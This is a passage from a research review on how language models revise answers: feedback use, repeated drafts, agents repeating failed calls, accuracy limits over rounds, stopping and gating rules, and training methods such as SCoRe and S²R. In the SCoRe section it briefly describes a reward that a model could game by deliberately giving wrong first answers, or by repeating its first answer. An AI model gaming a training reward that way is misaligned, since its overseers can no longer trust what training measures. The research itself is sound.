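| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

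Almost no model could hit an exact word count on the first try, so the length column mostly measures how well models use feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 3.1 8B scored within two points of each other before feedback and 20 points apart after it. Model size does not reliably predict this skill, since Llama 3.1 8B outscored a Qwen model four times as large.

To control for differences in first drafts, the researchers had pairs of models revise the same drafts. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 14B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B on 240 length tasks. Llama succeeded in 76–85% of cases and the others in 8–34%. When both revised GLM's drafts, Llama succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM 8.3%. The gap therefore comes from how the models revise.

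A further experiment kept the draft fixed and varied the number of words to be added or removed from one to 50. Llama 3.1 8B moved the word count in the right direction 90% of the time, while its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did so only 31% of the time. The same kind of training helped Qwen3 8B much less, raising its rate from 39% to 47%, and about half of its edits left the word count unchanged. Instruction training can evidently teach a model to act on such feedback, but it doesn't always.

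### Repeated drafts and the dialogue history

In 79–90% of failed attempts, depending on the kind of task, the model at some point returned a draft identical to an earlier one. Roughly 50–70% of failed attempts ended with the same draft three times in a row. A repeated draft receives the same report as before, so the next prompt adds little except another copy of the failed draft.

On length tasks, models that had repeated earlier drafts by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target. When every revision so far had repeated an earlier draft, the odds of success were about one-twentieth of the odds when none had. This doesn't prove that repetition caused the failures, since a model that was already unable to improve its draft would also repeat itself.

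Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested how dialogue history affects revision by deleting it. They took length tasks in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had just repeated a draft, and continued each one twice, with and without the earlier drafts and feedback. Both versions kept the current draft and its report in the prompt. Without the history, the next draft was new 42 percentage points more often for Llama and 49 points more often for GLM. The final success rate rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

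On the other kinds of task, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse. The share of cases in which the next draft was new changed by between −61 and +36 points, depending on the model and task. The final success rate changed by at most six points, except in one group of only 11 cases. Seeing old drafts can lead a model to repeat them, but it also lets the model check what has already failed.

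Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seq@K* that replacing earlier attempts in the history with a summary made little difference in programming but lowered success by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

### Agents that repeat a failed call

Repetition is a practical problem for agents, which are models that act by writing commands for a program to run. When a command fails, the software usually adds the command and the error message to the prompt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested the effect of this on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible commands to choose from, their average probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

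The failed call might become more likely because its text is now in the prompt, or because of what the error message says. Gumaan separated these effects by also measuring the probability after a neutral reply that said nothing about success or failure:

total change = (log p_neutral − log p_before) + (log p_error − log p_neutral).

Here p is the probability that the model writes exactly the same call again. For the largest model, the two terms were 11.67 and 2.24, for a total of 13.91. Averaged over the models, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message slightly increased repetition in this test, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. In a programming test, error messages slightly reduced repetition, but far too little to offset the effect of having the failed program in the prompt.

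Gumaan then let one of these models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks under different arrangements.

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt shows the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| The prompt describes the failure without the call | 16% | 33% |
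| The software deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| The prompt shows both, but the software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition because the model always chose its most probable next token, so the same prompt produced the same call. With random sampling, a new attempt could come out differently. The instruction not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition. The model solved four more tasks with it, but Gumaan couldn't identify why. Blocking repeated calls stopped most of the loops, but the model didn't solve any more tasks.

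Gumaan concludes that the prompt should change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call. New demonstrations meet both conditions, so they are worth trying on labelling tasks. It is unclear whether the same mechanism matters in large models. Larger models within a family showed a weaker effect, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating from models as small as those tested.

### How far the problem persists in the strongest models

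The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, solved at least 98.8% of the text-constraint tasks of each kind that Jiang, Liu and colleagues set. Strong models are also less sensitive to wrong drafts. One wrong draft lowered accuracy by about three percentage points for GPT-5 and two for Gemini 3 Pro, averaged over the 60 competition problems that Cheng and colleagues used.

Stronger models also fix more problems when given ordinary user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared a large and a small model on flawed responses from natural data. The large model fixed 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it, while the small model fixed 53% and 26%. Feedback helped the small model more, but that model still left nearly half the problems unsolved.

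Models can fail more easily on less precise tasks. Yen and colleagues gave 16 recent models up to five attempts at tasks in programming, instruction following and specialist fields, with feedback after each failure. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 842 of the revisions and rated 44% as dealing with all the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. In programming, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

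Advanced models can respond to correct feedback by changing the wrong part of an answer. In one task, GPT-5.2 played a side-hustle adviser who had to decline off-topic questions. The user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. After feedback that it should have declined, GPT-5.2 kept the answer in each revision and changed only the side hustle it recommended. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, declined on its third attempt.

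A model can also follow all the feedback and still fail, by breaking a requirement that its previous attempt had met. This happened mostly in tasks with many criteria. In a set of specialist-knowledge tasks, feedback from critics with access to the grading criteria helped five models repair 73.8% of the requirements they had first failed, compared with 36.5% when the models simply tried again. Even with this feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 solved only half of the tasks within five attempts, though no model solved more than about 14% in five independent attempts.

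Correct feedback is unusually easy to act on when it concerns a text constraint. "Delete seven words" specifies the change, and the model can confirm it by counting. Feedback on a factual or classification error usually leaves part of the judgement to the model. In the shop's case, a complete correction would give the label "billing", leaving nothing to test. If the feedback criticises the answer without naming the correct label, the model still has to reread the message and reach a different conclusion. The near-perfect scores on word counts are weak evidence that it would do so.

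## Repeated rounds, stopping and deciding when to revise

A system can revise the same answer several times or decide not to revise it. The balance between corrections and new errors can shift from round to round, because each round changes how many answers are correct at the start of the next.

### Where repeated revision leads

Recall that the confidence level, CL, is the chance that revision keeps a right answer, and the critique score, CS, is the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply these rates round after round. If Acc[t] is the accuracy after t rounds, then

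Acc[t] = CL × Acc[t−1] + CS × (1 − Acc[t−1]).

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and new errors balance. Setting Acc[t] and Acc[t−1] both equal to L and solving for L gives the limit:

L = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows how fast accuracy approaches it:

Acc[t] − L = (CL − CS) × (Acc[t−1] − L).

Suppose CL is 0.95 and CS is 0.20. Accuracy then approaches a limit of 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%, and each round leaves 75% of the remaining gap. The last row of the table shows the same model with a perfect stopping signal, which makes CL equal to 1 by ending revision as soon as the answer is right.

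| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 63.1% | 67.3% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 80% |
| 50%, perfect stopping signal | 60.0% | 68.0% | 74.4% | 100% |

The limit equals the break-even starting accuracy for one round, because 1 − CL is the harm rate and CS is the recovery rate. A model that starts above the limit loses accuracy in every round. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy.

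If a perfect signal stopped revision as soon as an answer was correct, any model that sometimes corrects its errors would eventually get every answer right, and so would random guessing among a few labels.

### Measured rates

Yang and colleagues (2024) measured both rates using a prompt that only asked the question again. The last two columns of this table follow from those rates.

| Model and test | First accuracy | After one round | CL | CS | Limit | Gap left after each round |
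|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.9% | 92.4% | 99.4% | 14.5% | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3% | 82.3% | 88.4% | 49.6% | 81% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-7B, MMLU | 47.8% | 47.9% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 50% | 97% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo corrects more of its errors than Qwen2.5-7B does, but it also changes more right answers to wrong ones, so over repeated rounds its accuracy approaches a limit below where it started. DeepSeek-7B hardly ever changes an answer, so it would need about 26 rounds to close half of a two-point gap between its starting accuracy and its limit.

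To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight models on eight tests, which included mathematics, programming, factual questions and instruction following. The predicted and measured curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the limit without exceeding it. They also gave Llama3-8B sets of answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right, and it converged to the same final accuracy each time.

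This is good evidence for the theory in the conditions tested, but those conditions favoured it. The prompt contained only the latest answer, so nothing from earlier rounds could change how the model treated a given question. Self-Refine and many other loops keep all the earlier drafts in the prompt, which can make a model repeat them. Models like DeepSeek-7B also produce an almost flat curve, which nearly any theory would fit.

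### When the rates change between rounds

Even if the rates for each question stay constant, the average rates for a whole test can change, because the easiest errors tend to disappear first, leaving the harder ones. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant averages over several rounds, but checked this only for Llama3-8B.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and half of its 50 wrong answers can never be fixed. The other 25 each have a 40% chance of being corrected, so the average CS in the first round is still 20%. CL is 0.95 as before, and any correct answer that revision spoils also has a 40% chance of being corrected in each later round. After one round, 57.5 answers are right on average, the same as with constant rates. But 25 of the 42.5 answers that are now wrong can't be fixed, so CS falls to 16.5% in the second round and 13.9% in the third.

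| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS stays at 20% | 57.5% | 63.1% | 67.3% | 72.9% | 80% |
| Half the initial errors are unfixable | 57.5% | 61.6% | 63.9% | 65.8% | 66.7% |

The difference doesn't show in the first round, so a forecast based on that round would overestimate the limit by 13 points. Even a perfect stopping signal would raise accuracy only to 75%.

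Rates do differ between easy and hard questions. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had one model solve arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution. The problems varied in how deeply their operations were nested. Predictions from a single pair of rates were off by 0.8 points on average when the new problems had the same mix of depths. When the new problems all had a single depth, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8. The shop would have the same problem if it measured its rates in a quiet month and used them during the Christmas rush, when the mix of complaints is different.

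Some models also run out of errors they can fix. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected about 20% of its errors in the first round and then made almost no further progress. At a constant 20% per round, it would have corrected nearly half in three rounds. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving and reached 68% and 61% by the third round. The paper attributes this difference to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from how it set up the problem. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a general rule.

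The harm rate can change too. In open-ended tasks, *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found quick gains in the first few rounds, but then more and more right answers turned wrong as the text drifted from its original meaning. In multiple-choice tasks, answers didn't drift, but models rarely overturned wrong ones. In both kinds of task, accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds.

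### Stability thresholds

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, compare the loop to a control system, such as a thermostat and the room it heats, except that the same model plays both parts. An answer is either correct or incorrect, and each round may move it from one state to the other. They recommend another round only if

recovery rate / harm rate > accuracy / (1 − accuracy).

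This is another form of the break-even condition. The right-hand side rises steeply with accuracy, and Reitich points out that it is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. With a harm rate of 1%, revision therefore has to correct more than 3% of the errors at 75% accuracy and more than 19% at 95%. At 95% accuracy, no recovery rate can make up for a harm rate above 5.3%.

If the rates are constant and CL is greater than CS, a model that starts below the limit never crosses it. Each further round helps a little, so the only reason to stop is to save time or compute. The threshold becomes useful as a stopping rule when the rates change, for instance when the text drifts and the harm rate rises.

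Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer. Only models with harm rates below 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among those that lost accuracy. When Liu and Meng gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that put verification first, its harm rate fell from 2% to 0%, and it gained 0.2 points instead of losing 6.2.

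The 0.5% boundary probably reflects strong models working on fairly easy tests. At 95% accuracy, a model with a harm rate of 0.5% needs a recovery rate of 9.5% to keep its accuracy from falling. A weak model can improve despite a much higher harm rate. DeepSeek V3.1 gained accuracy on the expert-level HLE questions even though it spoiled 63% of its right answers. At those rates, however, repeated rounds would raise its accuracy to no more than 21%, and one round had already brought it to 20%.

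Applying the threshold requires both rates, which often can't be calculated from published accuracies. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. Reitich calculates that it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and corrected anywhere from none to all of the 9 wrong ones. Anyone who wants to use the threshold therefore has to record whether each answer in a labelled sample was right before and after revision.

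### Rules for stopping

A system in use can't see whether an answer is right, so it has to stop on some other signal. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, built one from an error score between 0 and 1. The score combines three things: how much five fresh answers to the question disagree, how unsure the model says it is about its steps, and whether the model thinks each step follows from the one before. After each revision, the system applies these rules:

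- If the score has changed by less than 0.05, stop.
- If the answer has returned to what it was two rounds earlier, stop and use the version with the lowest score.
- If the score has risen by more than 0.1, restore the previous version.
- Stop after three rounds in any case.

For example, if the shop's model switched from "delivery" to "billing" and back to "delivery", the second rule would end the loop and pick the version with the lowest score.

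With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 58.4% without correction to 73.4% with at most one round, 78.2% with two and 79.8% with three, then slipped to 79.6% with four. Most of the gain came from the first two rounds. Accuracy was 76.7% without the component that decides when to stop, and 77.1% without the ability to restore an earlier version, so the stopping rules seem to have added about three points.

The test was favourable to the system because most of its 440 tasks contained an error that Wu and colleagues had planted, and Tsui found that models catch planted errors much more readily than their own. The comparison with a five-answer vote, which scored 67.5%, is also uneven, since the system draws five answers just to calculate its error score. The part of the error score that measures disagreement among fresh answers depends on how hard the question is, so it is a poor guide to whether the latest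 revision is an improvement.

A simpler rule is to continue until the model judges its own answer correct. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that this broke more answers than it fixed over repeated rounds, because the models couldn't reliably recognise correct ones. The researchers also sampled nine responses in each round and tested three rules, revising only if the model judged any, most or all of them wrong, but revision still mostly did more harm than good.

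Outside checks work better because they can raise the recovery rate and lower the harm rate together. *AMTFV* (2026) describes a method of verifying mathematics with tools that corrected 18.4% of wrong answers and changed 2.8% of right answers to wrong ones. ProgCo, an earlier program-based method, corrected 9.4% of wrong answers and made 3.7% of right ones wrong. At those rates, AMTFV would improve any model that starts below about 87% accuracy, and ProgCo would improve any that starts below about 72%.

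In programming, *ExeCRE* (2026) shows how the reliability of feedback affects later rounds. Its method generates tests from reference programs written for the same problem and filters out those whose reference program has a reliability score below 0.95. In one case, a solution that passed both the public and the hidden tests failed a test from an unreliable reference program, so a system without the filter would have tried to repair correct code. With the filter, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving in later rounds. One rival method levelled off early, and another stayed less accurate than the unrevised programs.

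### Always revising

Zhang tested one round of intrinsic self-correction in 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which models judge whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

These counts include some large changes in both directions. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Guessing would score about 50% on a yes/no test like BoolQ, so the 30.5% probably reflects both wrong answers and answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

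The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions and tried five instructions, ranging from strongly urging the model to keep its answer to strongly urging it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. The smallest loss came from a neutral instruction to check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. More forceful requests to switch added more errors than corrections.

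Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the prompt for Llama3-8B. Their BoolQ results show how it affects the limit, which follows from the two rates:

| Prompt | CL | CS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the question again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 68% |
| Encourages confidence | 96.1% | 8.9% | 70% |
| Encourages criticism | 54.6% | 62.3% | 58% |

With the critical prompt, the model was more likely to finish with the right answer if it had started with a wrong one. This makes CL − CS negative, so accuracy alternates above and below its limit instead of approaching it from one side. Demonstrations had the same kind of effect. CL rose and CS fell when the model was shown more examples of right answers being kept. Neither prompts nor demonstrations reliably improved both rates at once, which suggests that they mostly change how willing the model is to switch answers, not how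 well it can tell right from wrong.

### Revising only some answers

A gate decides which answers to revise. Zhang's gates use information available after the first answer, such as the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", the length of the response and whether it followed the required format. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which answers are likely to benefit from revision.

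Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give the condition under which a gate, which selects the answers to revise, raises accuracy. As with a verifier that flags answers, let d and f be the shares of wrong and right answers that the gate selects. If a is the accuracy before revision, and R and H are the recovery and harm rates among the selected answers, accuracy rises only if d / f is greater than (a × H) / ((1 − a) × R). For a model with 90% accuracy, a recovery rate of 20% and a harm rate of 5%, the gate must select wrong answers at more than 2.25 times the rate at which it selects right ones. If it selects 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, corrections add 1.2 points and new errors subtract 0.9, so accuracy rises by 0.3 points. Revising every answer would lower accuracy by 2.5 points, while a perfect gate would raise it by only 2. A gate is therefore often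 more useful for avoiding a loss than for producing a gain.

Zhang's results vary a great deal:

| Model and test | Never revised | Always revised | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, BoolQ | 84.1% | 74.5% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
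| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the gate allowed 276 corrections and 106 new errors, so revision became helpful instead of harmful. For Llama, revision already helped without the gate, which added only 0.6 points. With the gate, the DeepSeek model achieved less than half of the available gain, and Qwen3-Coder achieved none of it.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B is also far from typical. In a separate comparison, full gates beat both never revising and always revising in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Their median gain over the first answer was half a point or less on every test. Choosing one of these three policies for each model still left accuracy below the starting level in 10 of the 82 cases.

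Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records are incomplete. Not every result can be traced to a saved configuration, so it is unclear whether each gate was tested only on questions not used to design it. Some earlier training programs set their cut-offs using the validation data supplied to them. The records are also inconsistent in places. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 35.5% to 36.1% in the main results, but falls from about 35.5% to 8.3% in another set.

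Complete records for two models on GSM8K show how much the details of a procedure can affect the results. OLMo-3-7B scored the same before and after revision because the rule for applying its verdicts kept nearly every first answer, including 432 on which the model gave no explicit verdict. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its token limit in about half of its first attempts, so the experiment partly compared one piece of unfinished reasoning with another.

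### Gains from readable answers

Some apparent corrections may not involve a better answer. Suppose the shop's model concludes "billing" in its reasoning but reaches the length limit before stating a label. The scoring program finds no answer and marks the response wrong. If the second response ends with "billing", the program records a correction, although the model's conclusion hasn't changed.

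Chen and colleagues separated changes in whether an answer was readable from real changes of answer, mainly in models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations of model and test where unreadable answers were common, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves. When the researchers forced the models' existing reasoning to end in a readable answer, the difference between the total change in accuracy and the part due to changed answers shrank by a median of 71%. In a smaller test of two much larger models, revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but none of the gain came from changes between two readable answers.

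Llama-3.1-8B's starting score on GSM8K in Zhang's study was suspiciously low, so part of its large gain could come from fixing the format of its answers. In that case, a clearer opening prompt or a higher length limit would solve the problem with less compute than a second round.

When Chen and colleagues counted only real changes of answer, gates had little room to improve results. The smallest models often changed their answers, but their confidence poorly predicted which answers needed changing. Confidence was more informative in the more capable models, but they rarely changed their answers. Gating looked marginally worthwhile for only one combination of model and test, and the gain on new questions was negligible.

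A better gate would not be enough on its own, because the model must also be able to fix the answers selected for revision. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports that, for facts a model never learned, flagging more errors didn't raise accuracy unless the system also supplied the correct reference value. A gate also needs labelled examples for training, and the shop could use those same messages to train the model that checks or revises answers.

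## Training a model to check and revise

Labelled examples can supply feedback during training. A program compares the model's answers with the known ones, and the result changes the model's parameters. The trained model later revises its answers without external feedback, so its self-correction is intrinsic, but it still benefits from the feedback on thousands of earlier answers.

### Why copying corrections fails

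The obvious approach is to fine-tune the model on good corrections, which makes it more likely to write similar text. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH competition problems. For one data set, called STaR after an earlier method, they had the model answer many problems and revise its answers, then kept only the cases where it turned a wrong answer into a right one. For another, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with separately sampled right ones. They also tested versions with added examples of right answers that stayed right.

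The table compares these with SCoRe, their own method. The recovery and harm rates are calculated from the published results.

| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| STaR with unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
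| Pair-SFT with unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

In the basic STaR data, the first answer was always wrong, so the model saw no examples of keeping a correct answer. Adding such examples cut the harm rate but also halved the recovery rate. Adding them to the Pair-SFT data left revision with no effect on accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is distribution shift, meaning the mistakes in the training data differ from those the trained model makes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. In programming, too, a model trained with Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs.

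The other cause is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then barely edit it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This solves the first problem, because the model always practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent behaviour collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second answers, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn that reward by correcting mistakes or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and repeating is easier to learn.

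### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe makes it less rewarding for the model to repeat its first answer. In the first stage, training rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for changing how it produces the first. The first answers therefore stay about as flawed as before, and the model can improve its score only by revising them.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. Let r1 and r2 be 1 if the first or second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

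reward for the second answer = r2 + α × (r2 − r1),

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, for example, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 |

Under this formula, a corrected mistake earns more in total than two right answers, so training could in principle favour wrong first answers. There is no sign that it did, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

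### How much SCoRe gained

Revising lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4, and the paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between these changes. Of that improvement, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. If each model's rates of making these changes stayed constant over repeated revisions, accuracy would approach about 86% for SCoRe and 24% for the untrained model. However, Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so the rates might not hold over more rounds.

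The 15.6 points also depend on a weak baseline. The revision prompt began, "There might be an error in the solution above", which probably encouraged the untrained model to make needless changes. With Self-Refine, the same model lost only one point.

A fairer comparison is with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to give single answers. Its first answers were right 61.8% of the time, and revision lowered this to 59.4%. SCoRe's final accuracy of 64.4% is 2.6 points higher than that model's first-answer accuracy, a difference of 13 of the 500 test problems, but SCoRe requires a second response. Its final accuracy fell to 61.4% without the first stage of training and to 62.6% without the bonus.

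Kumar and colleagues also tested SCoRe with equal numbers of responses. A vote among 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5 points. The gain from revision was larger in programming. After Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on a different set of tasks, revision raised its accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, from 52.4% to 64.6%. Without that training, revision raised it from 53.7% to 56.7%.

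### Solving and checking in one response

SCoRe still needs a second prompt to start the revision. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to alternate between solving and checking within a single response. The model tries again if it judges its solution wrong and stops once it judges it right.

The training begins with 3,000 to 5,000 examples built from the model's own attempts. Each example has up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a check that rejects it, and then a correct solution with a check that accepts it. Harder problems get more failed attempts. Training covers the checks and the final solution but skips the wrong solutions, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate them. The next stage is reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems with known answers. It rewards either the final answer alone or each solution and each check separately.

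Ma and colleagues had to choose how a model should check an answer. Models tended to check by solving the problem again, which made them lenient. Qwen2.5-Math-7B recognised 91% of right first answers as right this way, but only 57% of wrong ones as wrong. When it learned to check without solving the problem again, the figures were 83% and 68%. Ma and colleagues chose the second method, although it was less accurate overall.

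The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of long solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. The last column uses the version that rewards only the final answer.

| Model | Before training | Long solutions | S²R examples | S²R with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 51.4% | 49.6% | 55.0% |
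| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 84.4% |

Little of the rise from 51.0% to 81.6% highlighted in the paper's abstract can be credited to self-correction. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, and its standard instruction-tuned version scored 83.2% without S²R. Copying long solutions also worked almost as well. Reinforcement learning made a clearer contribution, adding three to five points and, in the Qwen2.5 model, raising the recovery rate while lowering the harm rate.

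### Training a model only to judge

A model can also improve its answers without any reward for answering. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems and used an answer key to label each solution right or wrong. The models then earned a reward for judging their own solutions correctly. Each batch held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict.

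They compared this with the usual training, which rewards right answers, and with a schedule that alternates between the two. The models are versions of Qwen2.5, and the figures are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
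| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and used fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues think that better judgement lets a model skip pointless checks. Training to judge may also have helped accuracy by giving the models some practice at solving, since judging a solution often involves solving the problem, as Ma and colleagues observed.

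The reverse effect was weaker. Training the smallest model to solve problems left its accuracy at judging another model's solutions at 46%, while training it to judge raised this to 62%. The difference nearly disappeared in the largest model, which reached 69% after learning to solve and 70% after learning to judge. These results suggest that the gap between solving and judging may shrink as models grow, although the paper presents it as persistent. All the models were small and were tested only on mathematics.

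Better judgement also helped the models choose among several answers. Adding the smallest model's verdicts to a vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH and 1.4 on a set of olympiad problems. When the model had not been trained to judge, its verdicts made almost no difference on the olympiad problems and lowered accuracy on another test by 3.6 points.

### Training without an answer key

These methods all need known answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model can learn from its own verdicts instead. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out who lies.

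The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. The researchers labelled a solution right or wrong if the verdicts agreed strongly enough, and discarded it otherwise. Training then made the accepted solutions more likely than the rejected ones. In a second version, the model criticised and revised its solutions, and was trained to prefer revisions it had accepted over the drafts it had rejected. In the oracle version, an answer key supplied the verdicts. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

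| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own criticism and revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

With its own verdicts, the 4B model gained about 60% as much as it did with the answer key. A second stage of training on harder puzzles raised its score to 44.8%, but two stages with the answer key reached 53.3%, so the gap grew. The 12B model almost closed the gap by revising. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger models can make better use of their own criticism. This is plausible, but the 7B Qwen model gained only two points with its own verdicts, compared with 13 with the answer key.

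A sample of 100 revisions by the 4B model indicates the quality of this training data. One round of revision corrected 27 of 41 wrong solutions and introduced errors into 12 of 59 correct ones. That is a net gain of 15 correct solutions, but it still leaves many errors in the data the model learns from.

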